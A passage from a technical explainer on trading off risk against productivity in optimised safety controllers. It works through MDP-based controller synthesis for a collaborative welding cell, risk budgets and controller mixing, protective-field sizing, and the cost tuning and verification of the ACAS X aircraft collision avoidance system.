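- The controller objective rewards only the controller's own actions, through their effort and nuisance. PRISM restricts minimisation in such queries, so the team maximised these scores and treated higher values as better.

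They then measured accident freedom. For a state $s$ in which the controller has sensed a hazard but not yet begun to handle it, let $p_s$ be the probability that no mishap happens before the cell is safe again. If $H$ is the set of such states under a policy, the average accident freedom is

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{s \in H} p_s .$$

| Added to the model | Risk-reduction objective | Output objective | Controller objective |
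|---|---|---|---|
| Operator close to the welder (HC) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operator in the safeguarded area (HS) | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Burns from welding sparks | 0.29 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Operator and robot share the workbench (HRW) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operator reaches into the workbench while the robot is away (HW) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Arm touches the operator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arm collides harshly with the operator | 0.94 | 0.72 | 1 |

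In the largest model, the output objective brought average accident freedom down to 0.72, while the controller objective gave 1. Under the output objective, an accident was certain from at least one hazardous state. The lower figure is avoidable in this cell, since when the choices in the same model minimise mishaps, the average is 0.99 and no state falls below 0.93.

Gleirscher and Calinescu trace the difference to competition between rewards. A policy settles every choice in the model, including those of the operator, the robot and the welder. Suppose in some state the controller could stop the machines or the welder could perform another weld step. The weld step earns productivity and the stop earns none, so a policy that maximises output picks the weld step. If only the controller's actions earn rewards, the controller goes first. They consider this realistic because a controller is usually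 much faster than a person.

The averages are fragile because they give every hazardous state the same weight, however rarely a run visits it, and some cover very few states. The 0.71 for the fifth model is an average over seven states, which is the result if an accident is certain from two and impossible from the other five. The output column also jumps from 1 to 0.71, back to 1 and down to 0.72 as the models grow. When PRISM listed several optimal policies, the team evaluated only the first, so some of these jumps may depend on which policy it listed first.

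Gleirscher and Calinescu point out that high accident freedom doesn't prove that the controller works well either, because the policy may have picked convenient behaviour for the operator. In the later work, Gleirscher and colleagues made the controller and the other actors take turns, so that the controller can respond after every event. They also replaced the other actors' open choices with fixed probabilities, so an optimiser can't choose how the operator behaves.

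### Comparing the controllers

Gleirscher and colleagues also used the MDP approach to compare 18 controllers with each other and with a cell that has no controller. The controllers differ in how they respond to three hazards. The response to a person close to the welder made no difference to productivity or risk, probably because that person has already triggered the response for the safeguarded area. This leaves six distinct results, over a period of 50 steps:

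| Response at the shared workbench | Response in the safeguarded area | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit power and force | Stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Stop | Limit power and force | 46.26 | 49 |
| Stop | Adjust speed to distance | 48.15 | 59 |
| Limit power and force | Limit power and force | 49.90 | 58 |
| Limit power and force | Adjust speed to distance | 51.42 | 68 |
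| No controller | No controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The most productive controller yields 39% more output than always stopping. The paper reports that this output is 25% lower than without a controller, but the difference calculated from its figures is 20%. The controller's risk is 77% lower than with no controller.

The risks in the table add up exactly. Limiting power and force at the workbench adds 9, whatever happens in the safeguarded area. In the safeguarded area, limiting power and force adds 49 and adjusting the speed adds 59. The gains in output depend on the order in which the changes are made. Starting from a cell that always stops, limiting power and force at the workbench adds 7.69 units of output for 9 units of risk, or about 0.85 per unit of risk. Doing the same in the safeguarded area adds 9.20 for 49, or about 0.19 per unit of risk.

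This explains why the controller with 48.15/59 (productivity/risk) is a poor choice. It takes on a lot of risk in the safeguarded area but still stops at the workbench, where a gentler response would add little risk. The controller with 49.90/58 is both more productive and less risky, and the other five controllers are Pareto-optimal.

### What a single score selects

Gleirscher and colleagues don't set an exchange rate between risk and productivity, but their figures determine which option any given rate would select. With an exchange rate $\lambda$, each option scores its productivity minus $\lambda$ times its risk. Always stopping scores 37.06, and the controller with 44.75/9 scores $44.75 - 9\lambda$. The two are equal at $\lambda = 7.69/9$, or about 0.85. The same calculation for the other options gives the full list:

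| Exchange rate $\lambda$ | Option with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Above about 0.85 | 37.06/0 (always stop) |
| About 0.11 to 0.85 | 44.75/9 |
| About 0.057 to 0.11 | 51.42/68 |
| Below about 0.057 | 64.19/291 (no controller) |

No exchange rate selects 49.90/58, although it is Pareto-optimal. To score higher than 44.75/9, it needs

$$49.90 - 58\lambda > 44.75 - 9\lambda,$$

which requires $\lambda$ below about 0.105. To score higher than 51.42/68, it needs

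$$49.90 - 58\lambda > 51.42 - 68\lambda,$$

which requires $\lambda$ above 0.152. No number meets both conditions.

On a graph with risk on the horizontal axis and productivity on the vertical one, options with equal scores lie on a straight line with slope $\lambda$. Maximising the score moves this line upwards until it touches the last option, which can only be at a corner of the outer boundary. The option with 49.90/58 lies in a dent in that boundary, so the line never stops there. The straight line from 44.75/9 to 51.42/68 passes about 0.39 units above it and about 3 units above the controller with 46.26/49, which lies in the same dent.

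We can select these options by setting a risk budget. With a budget of 60, the most productive single controller has an output of 49.90 and a risk of 58, because the one with an output of 51.42 has a risk of 68, which exceeds the limit. With a budget of 50, the most productive has an output of 46.26 and a risk of 49.

A small change in the exchange rate $\lambda$ can also change which option the score selects. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.12 to 0.11 raises the selected option's risk from 9 to 68, and lowering it from 0.06 to 0.05 leads to an option without the safety controller. Since the risk unit has no physical meaning in this model, an engineer can't take the rate from an outside figure such as the cost of an injury. Doubling all the risk weights would halve every threshold in the table without making the cell more dangerous.

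### Mixing two controllers

A company could fill the dent by choosing at random between the controllers on either side of it. At the start of each period, it would choose the controller with output 51.42 and risk 68 with probability $q$, and otherwise the one with output 44.75 and risk 9. The expected output is $44.75 + 6.67q$ and the expected risk is $9 + 59q$. A risk budget of 60 allows $q$ to be as high as $51/59$, or about 0.86, which gives an expected output of 50.52. This is 0.62 more than the best single controller within that budget.

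| Risk budget | Best single option | Output | Best mixture | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 44.75/9 | 44.75 | 51.42/68 in 36% of periods, otherwise 44.75/9 | 47.12 |
| 50 | 46.26/49 | 46.26 | 51.42/68 in 69% of periods, otherwise 44.75/9 | 49.39 |
| 60 | 49.90/58 | 49.90 | 51.42/68 in 86% of periods, otherwise 44.75/9 | 50.52 |
| 100 | 51.42/68 | 51.42 | No controller in 14% of periods, otherwise 51.42/68 | 53.25 |

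The mixture for a budget of 60 has an expected risk of 68 in most periods and meets the limit only because the other periods are much safer. With a budget of 100, the best mixture turns off the safety controller in about one period out of seven, and anyone working during those periods faces a risk of 291. As in the cart example, the budget allows this because it limits only the average. An engineer can prevent it by removing the option to run without a controller, or by applying the limit to each period separately.

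The company can get most of the benefit without randomizing. If it uses the plan with output 51.42 and risk 68 in six periods out of seven, and the plan with output 44.75 and risk 9 in the seventh, the average output is 50.47 and the average risk is 59.6.

The search method affects whether an engineer sees the mixture or the single controller. PRISM's multi-objective queries allow random choices, so if the choice among the controllers were part of the MDP, the Pareto curve would pass above the single controller at 49.90/58. Gleirscher and colleagues listed the controllers one by one, which keeps that controller visible.

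Random choice has also appeared in a controller design for a mobile robot. Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, modelled a robot that carries parts between machines at a research centre in Sheffield. When a hazard arises during a movement, the robot stops, slows down or takes a detour, with probabilities that the designers optimise. For one movement, the model assigns these values:

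| Safeguard | Delay | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20 | 0 |
| Detour | 15 | 1 |
| Slow down | 13 | 2 |

The team varied the probabilities in steps of 0.2 and checked 456,976 combinations in just under an hour. They kept those with the best trade-offs between risk and delay.

Mixing two safeguards helps here only if they are neighbouring options. Stopping half the time and slowing down the other half gives an average delay of 16.5 and a risk of 1, which is worse than always taking the detour. Stopping half the time and taking the detour the other half gives an average delay of 17.5 and a risk of 0.5, a level of risk that no single safeguard gives for this movement.

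### Why zero risk doesn't rule out an accident

Always stopping has a risk of 0 in the cell comparison, which means only that the calculation added no risk weight during the 50 steps. The risk could also be 0 because the model is missing a hazard or a weight.

Missed detections should still have added some risk. If the range finder overlooks an operator, the machines keep running in normal mode, and the model counts risk in that mode, as the total of 291 without a controller shows. A total of exactly zero therefore suggests that this comparison left out sensor failures, although elsewhere the range finder misses 5% of entries.

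Another reason for caution about the totals is that Gleirscher and colleagues calculated productivity as a maximum and risk as a minimum. If the model still leaves some choices open, the two figures could come from different policies, and possibly no single policy achieves both.

They computed accident freedom separately, for a model with three hazards in which the controller and the other actors take turns:

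| Accident freedom | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a controller | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| With a controller | 63% | 97% | 100% |

The controller reduces the average probability of an accident from 13% to 3%. But the lowest probability of avoiding an accident stays at 63%, so from at least one state an accident still follows with a probability of 37%. Gleirscher and colleagues don't say which controller in the other comparison, if any, achieves the 97% average for avoiding accidents, so we can't tell from these figures how often a controller that always stops would avoid one.

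The fall from 13% to 3% is a 77% reduction, and the riskiest controller also reduces accumulated risk by 77%. The match is a coincidence, because the first reduction is in a probability averaged over states and the second is in a sum of weights over a run.

Accident freedom is the chance of avoiding an accident each time the cell enters a hazardous state, not over a whole shift. If accident freedom is 97% and the cell enters one hazardous state per shift, the chance of an accident during the shift is 3%. If it enters ten, and the outcomes are independent, the chance is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%. Accumulated risk counts repeated exposure, but its units can't be converted into injuries. A company would also need the probability of an accident over a whole shift, which neither figure provides.

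### Loops that collect reward for ever

Both welding-cell papers report trouble with loops in which a policy can keep collecting reward, which makes the maximum total reward infinite. PRISM helps find these loops, but the papers describe removing them from large models as laborious, and doing so can require intricate changes.

Such a loop could arise because moving the arm to the workbench and moving it to the welder both earn the productivity grade `h`, presumably for "high". If the arm could travel back and forth without carrying a piece, it could earn reward on every trip and never finish a workpiece. The model's guards allow the arm to go to the workbench only to deliver a piece or to collect one waiting there.

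The modellers also stop counting risk once the production cycle has ended, and they limit the comparison of controllers to 50 steps. The step limit makes every total finite, but if shuttling earns more per step than welding, a policy that maximises output will still shuttle until the limit. Rewarding only finished workpieces would be safer, although partial progress would then earn no reward.

### Guessed probabilities

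The cell model's probabilities are guesses, partly because the pandemic kept the team from collecting data in the laboratory copy of the cell. They include a 10% chance that the operator enters the cell knowing that the robot and welder are active.

Although Gleirscher and colleagues built the model to rely on comparisons more than on exact numbers, some rankings of the controllers do depend on the numbers. All of the risk of 48.15/59 comes from the safeguarded area, whereas 49.90/58 combines 49 from that area with 9 from the workbench. If the true risk in the safeguarded area is a fraction $k$ of the estimate, the first controller is the less risky of the two when

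$$59k < 49k + 9,$$

that is, when $k$ is below 0.9. Overestimating this one risk by a little over 11% is therefore enough to make a Pareto-optimal controller look inferior on both counts, if the productivity figures stay the same. The order of the risk weights would not reveal the error.

Stefanakos and colleagues also assumed the values for their hazards, and suggest that cameras or wearable sensors could supply better ones. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) proposes adding measures of uncertainty to make its risk analysis more robust. For the welding cell, an engineer could repeat each query with low and high estimates and prefer a controller that does well under both.

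### Tests in a digital twin

Gleirscher and colleagues translated one synthesised controller into program code and tested it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation that can exchange data with the real machines. Douthwaite, Lesage and colleagues (2021) describe the software, which they built on the game engine Unity, in *A Modular Digital Twinning Framework for Safety Assurance of Collaborative Robotics*. They note that engineers can use it to examine scenarios that would be too dangerous or expensive to reproduce physically. The pandemic restricted access to the laboratory, so the team did not test the controller in the physical cell.

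In each of 100 tests, a simulated operator reached across the workbench, entered the cell and walked up to the welder. The operator paused at four points for random lengths of time, so as to meet the machines at different stages of their work. The team checked every recording to see whether the controller detected each hazard promptly, whether it dealt with the hazard and resumed work, and whether any accident occurred. All 100 recordings passed. The slowest control cycle took about 40 milliseconds.

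These results are encouraging but can't confirm a very low accident rate. If 3% of such tests ended in failure, a run of 100 tests would still have about a 5% chance of passing without a failure. The simulated sensors also seem to have worked better than those in the MDP. If the range finder had missed 5% of entries, the chance of 100 tests without a miss would have been only about 0.6%. The tests therefore mainly show that the program responds correctly to hazards it detects.

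The model also assumes that the operator is trained and may make mistakes but has no harmful intent. The one failure came in the additional two-operator test described earlier. Gleirscher and colleagues note that an extended risk assessment would normally identify this case, and that it wasn't relevant to the process they studied. A tighter risk budget could not have prevented the failure, because the model didn't include a second operator and so assigned no risk to one.

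Stefanakos and colleagues also tried one of their controllers in a digital twin. The operator joined the robot at a polishing machine, and the safety controller requested a stop 14 seconds later, before the robot began to work. The robot stopped within a second and resumed after the operator had left. A single run can show that a stop works, but not whether the controller chooses among its safeguards with the intended probabilities.

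### Later work on choosing safeguards

Optimisation can also help engineers design the workstation itself. *Toward Reinforcement Learning for Selection and Parameterization of Appropriate Prevention Measures* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. In a simulation, the program selects and adjusts physical barriers, laser barriers and zones that limit the robot's speed. Its reward gives priority to reducing the risk of collisions and crushing, and then favours short cycle times and a small workstation. If the reward is a weighted sum of these goals, small changes in the weights could alter which safeguards the program selects, which is the same problem designers face with the exchange rate above.

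Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, avoid putting a price on safety. They choose the size of a robot's protective field, the area in which the robot stops if a person enters. The field's radius $R$ must satisfy

$$R \ge v\,t_r + v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right) + \frac{v^2}{2a} + C.$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $t_r$ the reaction time of the safety system, $v_h$ an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, and $a$ the robot's braking rate. The allowance $C$ covers measurement error and how far a person can reach into the field before the scanner detects them. The terms add up the distances the robot and the person can cover before the robot stops.

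For example, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared and an allowance of 0.2 metres, a robot needs a field radius of 1.51 metres when moving at 1 metre per second and 1.24 metres at 0.8 metres per second. A larger field therefore lets the robot move faster, but passers-by enter it more often and stop the work.

To find the best compromise, a camera records where people walk over several shifts. The software replays these movements against each permitted field and counts the stops each would have caused. It then recommends the field $j$ with the lowest value of

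$$c_s\,n_j + c_p\left(1 - \frac{v_j}{v_{\text{nom}}}\right),$$

where $n_j$ is the rate of stops, $v_j$ the speed that the field permits and $v_{\text{nom}}$ the robot's normal speed. The two cost factors, $c_s$ for stops and $c_p$ for slower movement, are both in lost cycle time, so nobody has to convert injuries into output.

The distance rule applies to every candidate field on every run, so the optimiser can't offset a dangerous shift with a safe one, as it could under a budget on expected risk. Camera errors can lead to a poor recommendation, but they can't disable the installed safety equipment, and a safety engineer reviews each proposal before anyone changes the cell. The protection still depends on the distance rule's assumptions, such as the walking speed.

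Bajrami and colleagues tested the method in two working cells, where productivity rose by 9% on average. In the cell they describe in detail, the safety distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres and still met the rule. They consider the figures only indicative because the test covered just two cells.

No other companies agreed to take part in the tests, and some of them worried about data protection. The two participants hesitated to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing, since every change requires a new risk assessment. The team therefore recommends choosing the field before the cell goes into operation. A company that wanted to alternate between two controllers would face the same obstacle, because both controllers and the switching between them would have to pass the assessment.

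## Aircraft collision avoidance: one cost scale for collisions and alerts

Aircraft collision avoidance involves the same kind of trade-off as the welding cell. A system that tells pilots to climb or descend can prevent a collision, but unnecessary alerts disrupt traffic and make pilots trust the system less. The designers of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) assign a large cost to a near collision and small costs to alerts, all on one scale, and solve an MDP for the advice with the lowest expected total cost.

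### From rules to a table of costs

ACAS X is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large airliners must carry. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS works. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the aircraft would pass too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. Many other rules cover poor sensor data and unexpected manoeuvres.

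TCAS has a good record, and in simulations it reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots comply. But its rules are hard to change. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) noted that the reasons for some rules had been lost, and that a recent correction had caused unexpected effects elsewhere in the logic. They proposed that engineers instead model the aircraft and pilots, set the costs, and have a computer work out the advisories.

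Kochenderfer (2011) presents a simple version for two aircraft that approach head-on, only one of which has the system. The state has five variables:

- the altitude of the other aircraft, called the intruder, relative to one's own
- one's own rate of climb or descent
- the intruder's rate of climb or descent
- the time until the aircraft meet horizontally
- the current advisory, including the time left until the pilot responds

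A grid with 21 values for each of the first three variables, 41 for the time and 23 for the advisory has about 8.7 million states.

Once per second, the system chooses an action. It can show no advisory, or tell the pilot to climb or descend at at least 1,500 feet per minute. It can later withdraw the advisory, strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute, or reverse its direction. The model assumes that the pilot starts to follow a first advisory after exactly five seconds and a changed one after three. At other times, both aircraft accelerate up or down at random.

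The backward recursion takes less than a minute on one processor and produces a table of the expected cost of each action in each state. During flight, the aircraft uses the table to look up the action with the lowest expected cost. Since its sensors are imperfect, the system averages the costs over the states it might be in. Suppose that showing no advisory has an expected cost of 0.2 if the intruder is level with the aircraft and 0 if it is well above, and that showing an advisory has an expected cost of 0.012 in both cases. If there is a 10% chance that the intruder is level, showing no advisory has an average cost of 0.02, so the system alerts, which it would not do if it considered only the intruder's most likely position.

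Some of the resulting advice is counterintuitive. If the aircraft are at almost the same altitude but still far apart, the lowest-cost action is to wait until it becomes clear whether the intruder will pass above or below. With five seconds or less to go, the system issues no new advisory, because the modelled pilot can't react in time and an alert would add its cost without preventing a collision.

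### How much an alert must achieve

Kochenderfer uses these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

A near mid-air collision, or near collision for short, normally means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In this simple model, it means that they are within 100 feet vertically when they meet.

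Let $p_0$ be the probability of a near collision without an alert and $p_1$ the probability with one. If we ignore later changes to the advisory, an alert that stays on for $n$ seconds is worth its cost when

$$p_0 - p_1 > 0.01 + 0.0001\,n.$$

On this scale, one near collision is as bad as 100 alerts, so an alert must lower the probability of a near collision by at least one percentage point, or by 1.2 points if it lasts 20 seconds. If the probability is only 0.8% to begin with, even a perfectly effective alert isn't worth issuing.

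The system compares alerting now with waiting, which leaves the option of alerting later. In one example encounter, a descend advisory had an expected cost of 0.012, compared with 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb advisory, so the system advised a descent. The 0.013 includes the cost of alerts that may follow as well as the risk of a near collision, so it doesn't mean a 1.3% chance of a near collision.

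Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten near collisions end in an actual collision, so a collision weighs at least as much as 1,000 alerts. It is hard to judge whether this weight is right, and Kochenderfer says that the costs were chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". In *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos set the alert cost at 0.001 and left the other costs unchanged. A near collision is then as bad as 1,000 alerts, and an alert only has to lower the probability of a near collision by a tenth of a percentage point to be worthwhile.

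The number of alerts depends on how the system estimates when the aircraft will meet, as well as on the exchange rate. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried three ways of estimating this time, all with the same costs. In a million simulated encounters, the number of alerts ranged from about 400,000 to 940,000, and near collisions from 11 down to 1.

Kochenderfer varied the alert cost from 0 to 1 and plotted the share of safe encounters against the share with alerts. Designers can use this plot to choose the alert cost that gives the fewest alerts at a required level of safety, without first deciding how many alerts a near collision is worth. As with the welding cell's exchange rate, this method finds only policies at the corners of the outer boundary.

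### Why the total says little about collisions

Kochenderfer compared the optimised logic with TCAS in a million simulated head-on encounters. Multiplying his counts by the costs shows what makes up the total, leaving out the small reward for time without an advisory:

| Event | Optimised logic: count | Optimised logic: cost | TCAS: count | TCAS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions | 3 | 3 | 169 | 169 |
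| Alerts | 690,406 | 6,904 | 994,317 | 9,943 |
| Strengthenings | 92,946 | 837 | 40,470 | 364 |
| Reversals | 9,569 | 96 | 197,315 | 1,973 |
| Total, rounded | | 7,840 | | 12,450 |

The optimised logic lowers the total by 37% but near collisions by 98%. Near collisions make up less than 0.04% of its total, mainly because it prevents almost all of them. If they rose tenfold to 30, the total would rise by 27, while cutting alerts by 1% would lower it by 69. A new version with both changes would therefore have a lower total despite ten times as many near collisions.

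Engineers therefore need to measure safety separately. They can use the same recursion if they keep the policy fixed and replace the costs with 1 for a near collision and 0 for everything else. An encounter in this model can have at most one near collision, so the expected sum equals the probability of a near collision. Kochenderfer's program computed this probability for all 8.7 million states in eight seconds. Engineers can also check how the policy performs if the model is wrong by using different transition probabilities from those used to find the policy.

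That check matters here because the million encounters and the policy came from the same simple model, which favours the optimised logic. Kochenderfer also tested the logic on encounters generated from nine months of US radar data. These tests included a "robust" version of the logic, which assumes the worst of three levels of random manoeuvring at each step of the recursion.

| Logic | Alert cost | Near collisions per 1,000 encounters | Alerts per 1,000 encounters |
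|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 11.3 | 929 |
| Optimised | 0.01 | 0.88 | 932 |
| Robust | 0.01 | 0.30 | 963 |
| Robust | 0.10 | 2.9 | 831 |

The advantage over TCAS shrinks from a factor of 56 to 13, and the optimised logic no longer alerts less often than TCAS. The last two rows show that, per 1,000 encounters, raising the alert cost to 0.10 avoids 132 alerts and adds 2.6 near collisions, or about one for every 50 alerts avoided. These encounters are much more dangerous than ordinary traffic, so the rates don't apply to everyday flying.

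### Nine rounds of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how a team started from the early costs and revised the logic nine times in fifteen months. Each time, the computer derived a new table from the costs. The team compared the table with TCAS on separate measures of safety, disruption to traffic and acceptability to pilots, rather than judging it by its total cost. They then changed the costs to correct the worst results.

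The main safety measure was the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The team estimated it from millions of simulated encounters. To count alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters recorded near 21 busy US terminal areas. They also looked at hundreds of encounters individually.

The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive alerts that tell a pilot to climb or descend. The team raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost that grows with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical rate and the advised one. Milder alerts, such as an instruction to level off, then replaced many of the disruptive ones. The added cost was easy to include because the aircraft's vertical rate was already part of the state.

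Reversals were a bigger problem. The first version had nearly five times as many as TCAS, and in one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The recursion counts only future costs, so nine earlier reversals don't raise the cost of a tenth. With the 2011 costs, ten reversals would add up to 0.1, a tenth of the cost of a near collision. The team raised the cost of the first reversal and made the cost of any further one infinite. An infinite cost bans further reversals, because no reduction in collision risk can outweigh it. To apply it, the system has to record that it has already reversed once.

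The first version also issued more frequent advisories to cross the intruder's altitude, 54% more than TCAS. Pilots are reluctant to cross because it means flying towards the other aircraft's level. By the ninth version, these advisories were 53% less frequent than with TCAS.

The final risk ratio was 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS, a reduction of 59%. The ratio includes unresolved near collisions, which would have happened without the system, and induced ones, which happen only because the system intervened. Induced near collisions fell from 1.62% to 0.81% but account for over half of the remaining risk. The paper gives 1.90% for unresolved near collisions under TCAS, but this is probably a misprint for 1.98%, which fits both the total and the reported improvement of 66%.

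The paper also gives two figures for the fall in alerts, 59% in the abstract and summary table and 50% in the text about the nine versions. Both are meant to count all alerts, including mild ones. The breakdown by operator supports 59%, since alerts fell by 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets. The overall fall could be as low as 50% only if many of the flights belonged to other operators. Disruptive alerts alone fell by 28%.

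According to Katz and colleagues, the US monitoring programme collects the messages that TCAS broadcasts when it issues an advisory. Because the recordings are selected this way, these reductions can show which TCAS alerts the new logic would omit, but not how often it would alert when TCAS does not. Holland and colleagues also simulated particular flight procedures, which can help find such cases.

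ACAS X did worse than TCAS on one measure. It strengthened its advisories 6% more often, because it starts with the mildest advisory that should be safe and strengthens it if necessary. The team accepted this increase. TCAS more often starts with a disruptive advisory and then weakens it, which happened more than 9,200 times in the recordings, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

### What probabilistic verification found

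Simulations can miss rare events, so in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) applied probabilistic model checking to the 2011 logic. They didn't have access to the tuned version. PRISM could load a simplified model but not analyse it in reasonable time, so they wrote their own software.

In their model, the pilot responds after a random delay rather than a fixed five-second one. Each second, the pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting to follow a first advisory and a one-in-five chance of starting to follow a changed one. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near collision is about 1 in 1,400. If the pilot always responds at once, it is about 1 in 43 million. Almost all the remaining risk in the model therefore comes from slow or absent responses.

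They also found situations in which a near collision is likely but the system shows no advisory, which could lead the pilot to think the conflict is over. This happens because a late alert carries a penalty and no longer helps. Such situations are rare, with a 0.3% chance of reaching one from the worst starting state.

Another finding was that the system sometimes issues split advisories, withdrawing an advisory and soon issuing another. In one example, it advised a climb for two seconds, withdrew the advice, and a second later advised a descent. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suspect that the costs encourage this. A direct reversal costs 0.01, while withdrawing the advisory for a second and then issuing the opposite one costs 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099. The difference is tiny, and the pilot responds more slowly to a new advisory than to a reversal. But with the alert cost of 0.001 from the other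 paper, the split advisory would cost only 0.0009, less than a tenth of the cost of a reversal.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou kept the costs the same and recomputed the policy on a finer grid, with more values for altitude and vertical rates. The new policy gave significantly fewer alerts but had a significantly higher probability of a near collision, although they had expected it to be safer. It was still better by the costs it was optimized for, because the extra detail allowed it to avoid alerts. Costs tuned on one grid may therefore strike a different balance between alerts and collisions on another.

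To avoid this problem, they recommend first setting targets for near collisions, alerts and reversals, then searching for costs that meet them. Their algorithm either finds such costs or proves that none exist. On a grid with about twice as many values per variable, it found a policy with a 14% lower probability of a near collision than the 2011 logic and almost the same rates of alerts and reversals.

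The computed risk also depends on the grid used for checking. For the 2011 logic, the computed probability of a near collision was 0.049% on a fairly coarse grid and 0.029% on the finest. Simulating about 39 million encounters without a grid gave 0.025%. The coarser grids overestimated the risk here, but they are not guaranteed to do so in every case.

### Pilots who don't respond

The policy depends on how the designers expect pilots to behave. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that logic optimised for a pilot who always responds as expected can become less safe when real pilots don't. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory.

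ACAS X now models the pilot's response delay as random, which changes its advice as well as the predicted risk. For example, if the pilot might respond in less than five seconds, an alert in the last five seconds can be worth its cost.

The published risk ratios also rest on a standard model of the pilot's response. We can estimate how much this matters by supposing that every pilot in that model complies, and that in reality a share $q$ ignores the advisory, whatever the encounter. If ignoring it leaves the risk as high as without a system, a risk ratio $R$ becomes

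$$(1-q)\,R + q.$$

| Pilots who ignore the advisory | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 1.5% | 59% |
| 5% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 24% |
| 10% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 14% |

If one pilot in twenty ignores advisories, most of the remaining risk comes from those pilots, and better logic can't remove it. Persuading one more pilot in a hundred to comply would then lower the ratio by about one percentage point, roughly half the reduction from replacing TCAS with ACAS X.

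Fewer unnecessary alerts could help with this by giving pilots less reason to distrust the system. An alert that damages trust today may contribute to a collision years later, but the MDP can't represent that effect because it covers only the last 40 seconds or so before two aircraft meet. The alert cost has to account for this effect, which is one reason it can't be derived from the inconvenience of a single alert.

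### Drones and several intruders

ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft, also has to allow for slower climbs and descents, so it can advise turns as well. Turns make it harder to coordinate two aircraft. In a vertical conflict, one should climb and the other descend. Aircraft that meet head-on should turn the same way, but when one overtakes the other, they should turn in opposite directions. If their paths cross, the best combination is less clear. ACAS Xu uses a second MDP to choose the message that one aircraft sends to the other.

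With several intruders, ACAS X judges each possible action by its worst expected outcome with any one intruder, rather than by the sum of the costs, and picks the action whose worst outcome is best. Good outcomes with the other aircraft therefore can't offset a serious threat from one. But this method doesn't always yield an avoidance manoeuvre. Katz and colleagues give the example of two intruders at equal distances to the left and right. Turning either way could be equally bad, so the system advises no manoeuvre.

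Some requirements are hard to include in the MDP, so ACAS X adds costs for them during flight, after looking up the values in the table. For example, an added cost discourages descents near the ground, and a large one rules out manoeuvres that conflict with the other aircraft's. Since the table was computed without these costs, its figures for later seconds may be based on a descent that the system would no longer advise.

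### Certification and deployment

ACAS Xa is the version meant to replace TCAS on airliners. Katz and colleagues report that it was flight-tested in 279 scripted encounters over two major campaigns, then during nine months of flights across the United States. These flights showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft needed further changes.

Approval has been slow. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a technical standard for ACAS Xa equipment in February 2020. In September 2023, the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) reported that nobody had yet applied for certification under it. US operating rules already allowed airlines to use ACAS Xa in place of TCAS, but European rules did not. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the system that airliners must carry.

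In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board, according to the bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The accident brought collision avoidance to Congress. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended, and they see the accident as a reason to develop ACAS Xr, the helicopter version of ACAS X. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* reports that an MIT simulation of the accident compared several systems and procedures, and that only ACAS Xr consistently avoided the collision.

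The House passed the bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. Its prospects in the Senate were uncertain at the time, according to AVI-GO's *ALERT Act Passes House; Business Jet Operators Temporarily Exempt from Mandatory Retrofit* (2026). According to a House Armed Services Committee summary, the FAA would have to set up a committee to recommend how to require ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS. This new committee would consider deadlines for new and existing aircraft and "an anticipated certification deadline" for ACAS Xa itself, which suggests that ACAS Xa had not yet been certified.

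## Planetary landings and rovers: limiting the probability of failure

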